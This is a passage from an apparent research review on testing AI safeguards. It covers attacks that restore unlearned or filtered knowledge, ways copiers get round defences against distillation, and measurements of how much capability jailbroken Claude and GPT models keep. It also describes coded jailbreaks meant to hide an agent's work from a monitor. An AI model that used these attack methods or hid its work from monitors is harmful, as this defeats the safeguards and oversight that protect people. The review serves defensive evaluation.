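Whether a model appears to have lost knowledge can also depend on how the evaluator asks. Two unlearned models refused all 159 direct questions about places, such as the capital of a country. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose possible answers and asked the unlearned models "yes or no" about each. When the true answer was on the list, the unlearned models picked it 90.8% of the time, which shows that they still recognised the facts. But an attacker gained little from this, because the small model did about as well alone. Over all 159 questions, its most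 common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the unlearned models' picks.

In another experiment, abliteration seemed to damage the protected model. Proud and Fram tested a defence that gives the attacker a false refusal direction to remove. After a successful attack, the protected models named the right film director in 0% to 46% of answers, against 57% to 61% for models with plain refusal training. On a separate set of films, the protected models ranked the right director first among four names at least 94% of the time. An evaluator who asked only open questions would have reported a large drop in accuracy, and an attacker with a list of candidate answers might have avoided most of it. The attack was also designed to remove refusals, not to recover facts, so a better one might do less damage.

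The file format can also mislead evaluators. Developers often train with more numerical precision than the published file keeps, so very small changes to the weights are lost to rounding when the model is saved. In some early runs, the models in training had lost 2.3 to 7.2 times as much of the target skill as the saved versions, measured by the probability they assigned to correct Perl code. Rounding also weakened some attacks. It erased about 82% of the attacker's gain with eight examples and the smallest training steps, but stronger attacks kept nearly all of their gain. A developer who tested only weak attacks could therefore mistake the effect of rounding for resistance.

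Proud and Fram suggest building refusal into the computations that a task depends on, so that removing refusal also damages the model's ability to do that task. Abliteration, rather than retraining, would trigger this built-in loss. They list the idea as future work and have no results yet.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* describes several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained this way. A program searched every document for technical terms linked to dangerous biology and flagged any with at least two. In the strictest version, the developers dropped all flagged documents, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final one. In a milder version, a small classifier put harmless documents back in the final phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute,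 and *Deep Ignorance* reports no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that reroutes activations.

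An attack on a filtered model does not have to damage it. The attacker is teaching the model something new, and the protection comes from the number of examples and the amount of computing this requires. The defence should therefore be judged by the sufficiency test against an attacker with a stated budget. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. That is a demanding test by the standards of this research, but it would use only a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

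An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. An attacker who has the right documents could read them without a model, so the danger depends on how much the model adds by explaining and applying them. The researchers also trained models on false biology to try to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

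In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the explanation for this resistance. Their argument starts from the fact that different sets of weights can define exactly the same model. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by a × b. With a = b = 1, or with a = 8 and b = 1/8, it gives identical answers. But if someone retrains a and b with small steps of size η, the product changes by approximately

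−η (a² + b²) × (slope of the error with respect to the product).

The factor a² + b² is 2 in the first case and about 64 in the second, so the second version learns about 32 times as fast at the start. Large language models contain many pairs of weights that can be rewritten in the same way, and the rewriting takes a single pass through part of the file.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and its unfiltered counterpart. They retrained each model on WMDP biology questions in three separate runs of 293 steps, and held out some questions for testing.

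| Version | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the biology and the rewriting had not changed its answers before retraining. In a single run, a similar rewriting of a small unlearned model cut its recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

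These results show that slow retraining does not imply missing knowledge. They also undermine any guarantee based only on how much information the published model contains. Such a guarantee would have to hold for the fastest-learning version of the weights, because an attacker can easily switch to it. For the same reason, a developer would gain little by rewriting a model's weights to slow its retraining.

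The results do not show that the filtered model had learned the biology, or that filtering is useless. Rosati and colleagues call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the weights are written, but in their discussion they limit the claim to certification and accept that filtering can slow an attack. On unseen questions, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though three runs are too few to be sure of that gap. Their attack ran for 293 steps on test-style questions, whereas the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps on scientific text. Nobody has yet repeated the 10,000-step attack on the rewritten model.

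Until somebody does, a developer who relies on filtering should let testers rewrite the weights before retraining the model, give them the relevant documents to use alongside it, and have them spend the assumed attacker's whole budget. If the model still falls short of the harmful level H, it passes the sufficiency test for that budget, whether missing knowledge or slow learning held it back.

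## Judging defences against copying a model through its outputs

A developer that keeps its weights private avoids the attacks in the last two sections, but its customers still see the model's answers, and a rival can train on those. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for customers.

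These defences protect a skill, and the damage appears in another model, the student that the copier trains on the teacher's outputs. The removal attack is anything the copier does to make outputs that the defence has altered useful for training again.

### Natural loss and added loss

A student model usually falls short of its teacher even without a defence against copying. One reason is that the teacher computes a probability for every possible next word, but the customer normally sees only the word it picks. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a student learns more from the full probabilities, and that many providers have stopped returning them. Many services also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the student may be a smaller model.

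In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (the student) on the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (the teacher). With no defence, the teacher scored 72% on MMLU and the student 52%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 90% and 65%. The student's score was 28% lower than the teacher's on both tests, and this shortfall is the natural loss.

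A defence has to add to the loss that a student already shows when trained on unaltered outputs. The added loss is the share of that student's score that the defence removes.

If a defence lowers the student's MMLU score from 52% to 40%, it has reduced the score by 23%. A defender who compared the 40% with the teacher's 72% would report a loss of 44%, although most of that gap would exist without the defence.

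Natural loss is incidental, and a copier with a better starting model can probably reduce it. In the tests in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), the student was already a capable 7-billion-parameter model, and it came within 14% of its teacher on competition mathematics. The deterrence test also requires the score the copier's model could reach without copying, which is part of the copier's outside option.

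### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues' defence changes how the teacher picks each word, so that the text remains plausible but makes poor training material. The owner doesn't know which model the copier will train, so the defence uses a stand-in called the proxy student.

Let ℓ be the proxy's error on a set of reasoning examples. Suppose the proxy takes one small training step on a candidate word w. The harm from learning that word is

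Δ(w) = ℓ after the step − ℓ before the step.

If Δ(w) is positive, learning to write w at that point makes the proxy worse at reasoning. But calculating Δ(w) directly would take a separate training step and test for every word in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word.

Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, Δ(w) depends on how closely two directions agree: the one in which training on w moves the proxy's weights, and the one in which the proxy's error rises fastest. Moving the weights in the direction of rising error and checking whether w becomes more probable gives the same information. The owner therefore prepares two copies of the proxy in advance, one shifted slightly towards higher error and the other towards lower error, and estimates

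Δ̂(w) = [log p(w | worse copy) − log p(w | better copy)] / 2ε,

where ε sets the size of the shift. A word counts as harmful if the worse copy is more likely to write it.

The teacher then picks each word with probability proportional to

exp(log p(w | teacher)/τ + λΔ̂(w)).

The temperature τ controls how often the teacher picks a word other than its most probable one, and λ is the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes as usual.

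Suppose τ is 1, the teacher gives two words equal probability, and Δ̂ is +10 for the harmful word and −10 for the other. With λ at 0.05, the harmful word becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other, or 73% against 27%. If the teacher had given the harmful word 1% and the other 99%, the harmful word would rise only to 2.7%. A small λ therefore mostly affects the output where the teacher finds more than one word plausible, while a larger λ also causes mistakes where only one word is correct.

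On MMLU, the defence reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4% and lowered the student's from 52% to as little as 40%. Raising the temperature instead, until the teacher lost the same amount, left the student at about 52%. On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the owner did not need to guess the copier's model. The defence roughly doubled the computation needed to generate each answer.

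At a much stronger setting, the student did worse on GSM8K than it had without copying, so the defence passes the deterrence test against a copier who trains on unaltered outputs. But the teacher's accuracy fell to about 70%, so customers would get three times as many wrong answers as before.

### Nine simpler defences

Jiang tested nine defences that an owner can apply to a finished answer. The defences reworded answers, replaced some with wrong ones, cut them off at a maximum length or removed the reasoning. The table gives the strongest version of each. The last column is the share of its own mathematics accuracy that the teacher lost, which measures the harm to customers.

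| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Loss to customers, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – |
| Rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

No defence protected the model well while doing little harm to customers. Wrong answers reduced customers' accuracy by 24% and the student model's by only 2%, probably because a customer who gets a wrong answer has no other answer to rely on, while the student also learns from thousands of correct ones. The wrong answers did somewhat more damage to the student's conversation, lowering its rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

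Removing the reasoning was the only defence that greatly reduced the student's mathematical ability, but its reported effects on both the student and the teacher look too large. Jiang describes the defence as deleting the reasoning after the teacher has finished, which should leave a correct final answer correct. Yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the deletion often removed or garbled the answer too. If so, the student trained on many faulty answers, and its poor score is not due to missing reasoning alone. Commercial services that hide the reasoning still return the full final answer, so their customers mainly lose the chance to check how the model reached it.

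Removing the reasoning did not protect programming at all. Jiang suggests that a program contains the logic of its solution, so a student model can learn from the code alone. This is a serious weakness, because Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities, which it lists as coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

These results cover one teacher and one student from the same family. The copier also used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on every answer. A more skilful copier should do at least as well, so the defences' failures in the table are more reliable than the one apparent success.

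### Copiers who adapt

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested a copier that gave more weight in training to the outputs that helped the student most. The copier asked no new questions and changed none of the text. The table gives the results on GSM8K. "Product of experts" is the paper's own defence. It mixes the teacher's word probabilities with those of a proxy student, so that the teacher avoids text that only a stronger model would be likely to write.

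| Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Choosing the weights cut the loss added by antidistillation sampling from 40% to 9%, while customers lost 6% of the teacher's accuracy. The newer defence took less time and did slightly better against this copier, but its added loss was still only about 13%. An automatic judge also rated the reasoning as easier to follow under the newer defence, and its ratings broadly agreed with a person's on 30 examples.

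Allouah and colleagues' theory helps to explain the recovery. Let v be the value of an output to a student. The owner's best response is to multiply the probability of each output by e^(−λv), and the copier's is to multiply its weight in training by e^(ηv), where λ and η measure how strongly each side reacts. The student then learns as if from the original outputs multiplied by

e^((η − λ)v).

If both sides estimate v in the same way and η equals λ, the two factors cancel and the defence has no effect. In practice, the copier has a limited number of outputs and cannot give weight to useful ones that the teacher never produced. But the experiments used only a few thousand questions, and a copier with millions of outputs can ignore most of them and still have enough to train on.

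Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against other simple responses by the copier. Some altered outputs contained long repetitions, and deleting these raised the student's score above what it was without copying, at every setting that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. Asking again also helped the student, which recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings when the copier could make twice as many queries as it had questions. A small change to the options the service gave callers extended the recovery to the stronger settings, so a test result may not apply to a service with different options.

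A defender could object that no copier can make unlimited queries. Libon and colleagues propose a "matched-utility" budget, which allows the copier as many attempts as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer from the weakened teacher. A stronger defence causes more mistakes, so customers must ask more often and the copier's budget grows. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. The approach depends on the copier recognising a correct answer, which is easy for school mathematics and for code that comes with tests, but harder for legal advice.

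Most evaluations also end when the student finishes copying. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) then trained their students further on problems with checkable answers, as developers of reasoning models normally do. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two milder strengths, the students nearly caught up with one that had learned from unaltered outputs. They also did better than a model that had the same further training without copying, so copying was still worthwhile. At the highest strength, the damage to the students lasted, but the teacher was also of little use to customers.

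Further training also weakened the protection from hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues found that a student could learn about as much from the summaries and answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return as from the full reasoning. Their students had at most 3 billion parameters and studied only mathematics, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that a rival company would train. But it casts doubt on any claim about hidden reasoning that rests on a test made straight after copying.

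### Changing the style for suspected copiers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, proposed a different kind of defence, in which the service first decides whether a user looks like a copier. Honest customers get the normal answer, while suspected copiers get one in an awkward style. The service produces this style by shifting the teacher's activations as the teacher writes. The four styles are informal thinking aloud, heavy jargon, opening with an irrelevant digression, and starting with a wrong method before correcting it. The service switches between them so that the copier can't easily learn to recognise the pattern.

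A mixture of the four styles lowered the GSM8K scores of three of the four students by 9% to just over 11%. On a harder mathematics test, the same three lost between 6% and 12%. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7% on both tests. All these figures are relative losses. The effect was much weaker on two multiple-choice tests, perhaps because the listed options help a student find the answer even if it has learned to reason badly.

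Ngo and Chattopadhyay also documented failures in two earlier defences, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, which retrains part of the teacher. They used the same Gemma model as the teacher for all three defences. Without a defence, it took 200 seconds to write 20 answers.

| | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with repeating loops | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
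| Answers with no final result | 19.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Time to write 20 answers | 719 seconds | 1,107 seconds | 236 seconds |

The failures matter because a copier can easily find and discard answers that repeat forever. After Ngo and Chattopadhyay discarded such answers, the three defences harmed students by similar amounts, so the main advantages of changing the style are speed and cleaner text.

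The style defence had little effect when a capable language model rewrote the answers in plain prose before training. For some styles, the rewritten answers became better training material, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed. An older paraphrasing program did not remove the damage, so a defender who tested only that program would have concluded that the defence was robust.

The defence also depends on recognising copiers, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave to a separate detector that they did not build or test. The student did about as well with half of its training answers altered as with none altered, and its performance dropped markedly only when they altered three quarters. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and one network mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers, so catching three quarters of a copier's requests could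 be difficult.

An owner with a detector that good could close the accounts. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reply that a banned copier opens new ones, while one who receives spoiled answers wastes money collecting them and may notice only after training. That is a reasonable argument for adding to the copier's cost C, but a copier who rewrites the answers avoids most of the loss.

### What helps a customer also teaches a student

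All these defences face the difficulty that a student model learns from the same correct and complete answers that customers pay for. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof and a copier who asks for the same proof to improve a model. The two requests may be identical, and leaving out steps would harm both. Rewording the answers, which keeps their meaning, did not harm Jiang's student model.

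Defenders can reply that some details affect a student model more than a human reader. A person reading one answer can ignore what is irrelevant, but a student trains on thousands of answers and imitates everything in them, including the flaws. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's results with digressions support this. On GSM8K, the teacher was more accurate when it digressed than in any of the other three styles, but one student lost up to 32% of its accuracy after training on the digressions.

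Other defences use the same difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning and keeps it coherent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten reasoning reduced student models' scores on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, close to guessing. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can make the reasoning much less readable, so the owner may have to choose between protection and clarity.

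The reply is correct about a student model that imitates whatever it receives, but it is much weaker against a copier who prepares the material before training on it. A language model can probably delete anything that a reader can easily skip. For lasting protection, the owner would need to find something to withhold that customers don't need and copiers can't reconstruct. Hidden reasoning once looked like the best candidate. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that a copier may not need an exact reconstruction.

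Some copying doesn't involve the teacher's reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to guide another model's training. Spoiling explanations would not prevent this, and false grades would harm honest customers who use the model for grading.

### A rival content to be some months behind

Suppose a rival laboratory wants to sell a cheaper model and does not mind being some months behind the leader. A model trained on unaltered outputs would be worth 100 to it, after allowing for the natural loss. Copying costs 5, and the rival could build a model worth 80 without it. The defence must therefore reduce the copied model's value by at least a further 15% to deter the rival.

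If losses in test scores are a fair guide to losses in value, antidistillation sampling passes against a rival who trains on everything equally, because the added loss on GSM8K was 40%. It fails against a rival who weights the training data selectively, because the loss was only 9%. The mixture of styles also fails, with losses of 6% to 12% even before anyone rewrites the answers. If the rival's own model were worth 90, the required loss would drop to 5% and several of these defences would pass, but only because the rival would have little to gain from copying.

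The cost of extra queries is unlikely to change the result for a well-funded company. Jiang puts the price of a few thousand queries at tens of dollars, or roughly a cent each. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report would cost about $160,000. Long programming tasks cost far more than school mathematics, but even at a hundred times the price, three companies would share a total of $16 million.

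The sufficiency test depends on the harm. If the owner fears losing customers to a cheap rival, and customers would switch to a model worth 75, the defence has to destroy more than 25% of the copied model's value. A loss of 9% to 12% leaves a model worth about 90, so the defence fails. Anthropic is also concerned about safety, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. For this harm, H is the level at which a particular dangerous skill becomes useful, and a drop in mathematics scores is weak evidence about that skill.

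The rival may also care more about time than about test scores. An added loss of 10% could mean a delay of a few weeks or several months, and none of these experiments measured the delay. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Each release therefore gives a rival a new chance to catch up. The owner can change its defence at any time, but this doesn't affect answers the rival has already collected.

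A defender who wants to show that a defence deters copying should measure the student model after the copier has cleaned the outputs, queried the original model again and trained the student further. The baseline should be the same student with the same further training but no copying. The tasks should include programming and using software tools, because the reported campaigns targeted these abilities. A watermark in the outputs might later help prove copying, but it does not make the student worse.

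For a narrow and dangerous skill, an owner may do better to withhold answers than to spoil them. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which a rival developer tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills. Safeguards that stop the model from answering such questions reportedly defeated the attempt. These safeguards also deny some honest security researchers a useful service, but customers with other kinds of questions still get complete answers.

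## Testing whether the loss shrinks as models improve

A rival who gets round safeguards like these is using a jailbroken model, which may give worse answers than an honest customer gets. Nikolić and colleagues measured losses of up to 92%, but in models that are now old. Anyone relying on such a loss needs to know whether it persists in the next release. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

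### Five Claude models under 28 attacks

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's own safeguards. Nineteen disguised the question in some kind of code, and nine left it readable. They tested the jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They ran one model, Opus 4.6, both at its standard setting and at maximum thinking, where it reasons for much longer before answering. Each score, with or without a jailbreak, is the best from the paper's ten ways of asking.

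The table gives averages over the five tests and, under attack, over the jailbreaks.

| Model | Score without attack | Score under attack | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

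The absolute loss fell from 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Nearly two thirds of the relative loss at that setting came from one test, CloningScenarios, which asks about joining pieces of DNA in several steps. On the other four tests, the loss averaged 3.5%.

### Why stronger models lose less

Stronger models handle convoluted input better. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy correlated with success at decoding the question at 0.79. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Readable jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's performance much more than Sonnet 4's, and from Sonnet 4 onwards the loss mostly stayed below 10%.

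Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and the pattern held for coded and readable jailbreaks separately. The loss did not clearly depend on how unusual the text looked. A long prompt gives the model more to work through before it reaches the question, and a stronger model makes fewer mistakes while doing so. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this extra work competes with the reasoning the question needs, but they did not test the idea.

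Larger Llama models may have done no better than smaller ones in the 2025 experiments because the most damaging attacks reworded the question, and a more capable model cannot restore a condition that the rewording dropped. An encoded question still contains all the original information, so a more capable model can recover it.

### A worked sufficiency test

Suppose a developer argues that jailbreaks degrade Opus 4.6 so much that it is no more useful to an attacker than the older Sonnet 4.5. The harmful level H is then just above Sonnet 4.5's score without an attack, and the loss must be at least 1 − (Sonnet 4.5's score ÷ Opus 4.6's score). The table applies this formula to Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking.

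| Test | Sonnet 4.5, no attack | Opus 4.6, no attack | Opus 4.6, under attack | Loss needed | Loss measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 74.2% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 19.7% | 5.5% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | 86.4% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| VCT (virology) | 61.5% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 62.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
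| CloningScenarios | 66.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 31.2% | 24.5% |

The argument fails on all five tests, though by only 1.4 points on WMDP. If the average score under attack is above H, at least one attack must leave the model above H. That attack might not get past the safeguards, since most of the 28 attacks no longer get past Anthropic's current ones. But the strongest attack known at the time did get past them, and it barely reduced the model's performance.

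The result depends partly on the thinking setting, which Sonnet 4.5 did not have in these tests. At its standard setting, the attacked Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 on only two of the five tests. But an attacker who can choose the setting will choose the better one, so the comparison at maximum thinking is the right one for the defender.

Whether H should be set at Sonnet 4.5's level depends on the attacker. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic science education to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sonnet 4.5 had the same level of protection, so Anthropic already thought a model of that ability should be guarded against misuse by novices. H is probably higher for experts. The Florida radio station WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 was "well below the threshold"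 for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. We can't tell from the five tests how far above Sonnet 4.5 that threshold lies, or whether a jailbroken Opus 4.6 reaches it.

### Where a loss remained

Losses tended to be larger on tests that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needs by comparing each model's best score with its score when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning added 1 point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all models and settings, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of the score on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

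With only five tests, other differences between them could produce the same pattern. At maximum thinking, the loss on GPQA Diamond fell to 5.5%, while the loss on CloningScenarios was 24.5%. The cloning questions are long, and encoding makes them much longer. A typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a cloning question, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. CloningScenarios is also small. Its scores without an attack are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests it has 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

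The largest average loss came from a preliminary trial in which the model worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating parts of open-ended biology tasks. The trial used nine of the jailbreaks, 30 tasks and a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost 40% of that on average with one. Since this version does not refuse, the jailbreak prompts themselves caused the loss.

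The 40% loss could be too high or too low. The coded jailbreaks were meant to keep the agent's work unreadable to a monitor, but did so for only 28% to 77% of its turns on average. A monitor could have read the rest and stopped the agent, and staying hidden throughout would probably have increased the loss. But the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks from ones made for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose less. The losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so the average is a poor guide to the best attacker's loss.

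All these results come from one company's models, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other models and assume that the losses carry over to harmful requests. Both are plausible, but the experiment tests neither.

### A later model from another company

A similar measurement in OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026) removes some of these doubts. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. It then applied the best one to GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may use software tools hundreds of times. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, a relative loss of 0.7%.

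The result covers a different company, a newer model and long tasks close to the real harm. It shows that long agent tasks need not cause a large loss. It does not directly contradict the 40% from the biology trial, because OpenAI reported its best attack while Zhu and colleagues averaged nine hastily adapted ones. Blocking provided all the protection. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI made changes.

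OpenAI also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found reusable jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's capabilities on public tests of hacking skill. The institute had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would, which helps explain how quickly it found the jailbreaks but not why they appeared to leave the model's capabilities intact.

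### Four ways in which progress changes the inequality

AI progress can change the deterrence inequality, (1 − L)U − C ≤ B, by improving the jailbroken model, the attacker's tools, the quality judge or the available alternatives.

| What improves | Effect | Defences affected most | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked model tolerates more | L falls | Safeguards against jailbreaks | The attacker |
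| The attacker's tools repair more | L falls | Watermarks, cloaks, outputs altered to prevent copying | The attacker |
| The quality judge makes fewer errors | L falls for attackers who can try again | Text watermarks, safeguards on technical advice | The attacker |
| The outside option gets better | B rises | All of them | The defender, on the deterrence test only |

Tolerance instead helps the defender against adversarial perturbations, where the attacker wants the model to fail. The attacker must make larger changes to fool a model that copes better with distorted pictures. But Bartoldson and colleagues expected this improvement to level off, and large vision-language models have not become hard to fool just by becoming more capable.

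Even if L stayed the same, a more capable model would leave the attacker with more capability. On CloningScenarios, for example, the relative loss rose from 17% to 25% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, but the score under attack still rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. A defender who reported only the loss would say that the protection had improved, although the attacker now gets more correct answers.

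Repair tools matter most when the attacker has a copy of the protected object and can work on it in private. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, about a tenth of attacks removed a text watermark while preserving the text's quality. Rewriting with a newer model would probably succeed much more often. An image generator that draws hands and lettering correctly will do less damage when it redraws a marked photograph.

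An attacker who can make several attempts benefits from a better way to judge which answers are correct. Suppose a jailbroken model answers a technical question correctly 60% of the time, and the same model without safeguards does so 80% of the time. With one attempt each, L is 25%. If the attacker can recognise a correct answer and makes three independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, with the jailbroken model and 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, with the model without safeguards. L is then less than 6%. Repeated attempts don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

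Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a lower rating if only some of its outputs work and the user needs expertise to pick them out, because the attacker then has to supply knowledge that the model was supposed to provide. A second model that could reliably pick out the working outputs would remove much of this protection, even if the first model and the jailbreak stayed the same.

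The outside option affects every defence. Anthropic's scale measures a jailbreak's benefit against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A weakly protected model can serve as the outside option even if its developer meant it to refuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak for four leading models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every dangerous subject tested. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These amounts belong in C, but they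 also affect B, since an attacker who gives up on a well-protected model can use a less protected one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that unskilled attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of tests.

A rising B lowers the required loss only if B grows by a larger percentage than U. Suppose, ignoring the cost of the attack, that a new model is worth 100 to the attacker (U) and the best alternative is worth 60 (B), so the required loss is 40%. If the next generation brings these to 150 and 90, the required loss is still 40%. If the alternative reaches 135 instead, the required loss falls to 10%. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's open-weight models are closing the gap with the United States. A narrower gap would make the deterrence test easier to pass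 for American companies' closed models. It would not help with the sufficiency test, and attackers would have better models to do harm with.

### Plotting the loss across generations

A defender who claims that a loss will last should plot it against capability. For jailbreaks, this is the capability of the attacked model. For a watermark or a cloak, it is the capability of the attacker's tools, measured on the same set of protected objects throughout. The plot should show the loss under the best attack that gets past the safeguards, with the mean as a second line. Each kind of task needs its own plot, because an average would hide a case like CloningScenarios. A companion plot should show the score that remains, with a horizontal line at H.

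Release date is a poor proxy for capability. Haiku 4.5 came out after both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but lost more than either because it is a smaller model. In order of release, the losses in the Claude experiment go down, up and then down again. The loss also fell only modestly between successive versions in the same range, from 24.3% to 18.6% between the two Sonnet models and from 11.8% to 11.4% between the two Opus models at the standard setting. Much of the trend therefore comes from differences between small and large models sold at about the same time.

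The score without an attack is a convenient measure of capability, but it is also used to calculate the relative loss. If a model scores low on the baseline test by chance, it will seem both less capable and less damaged by the attack. Measuring capability with separate tests avoids this problem.

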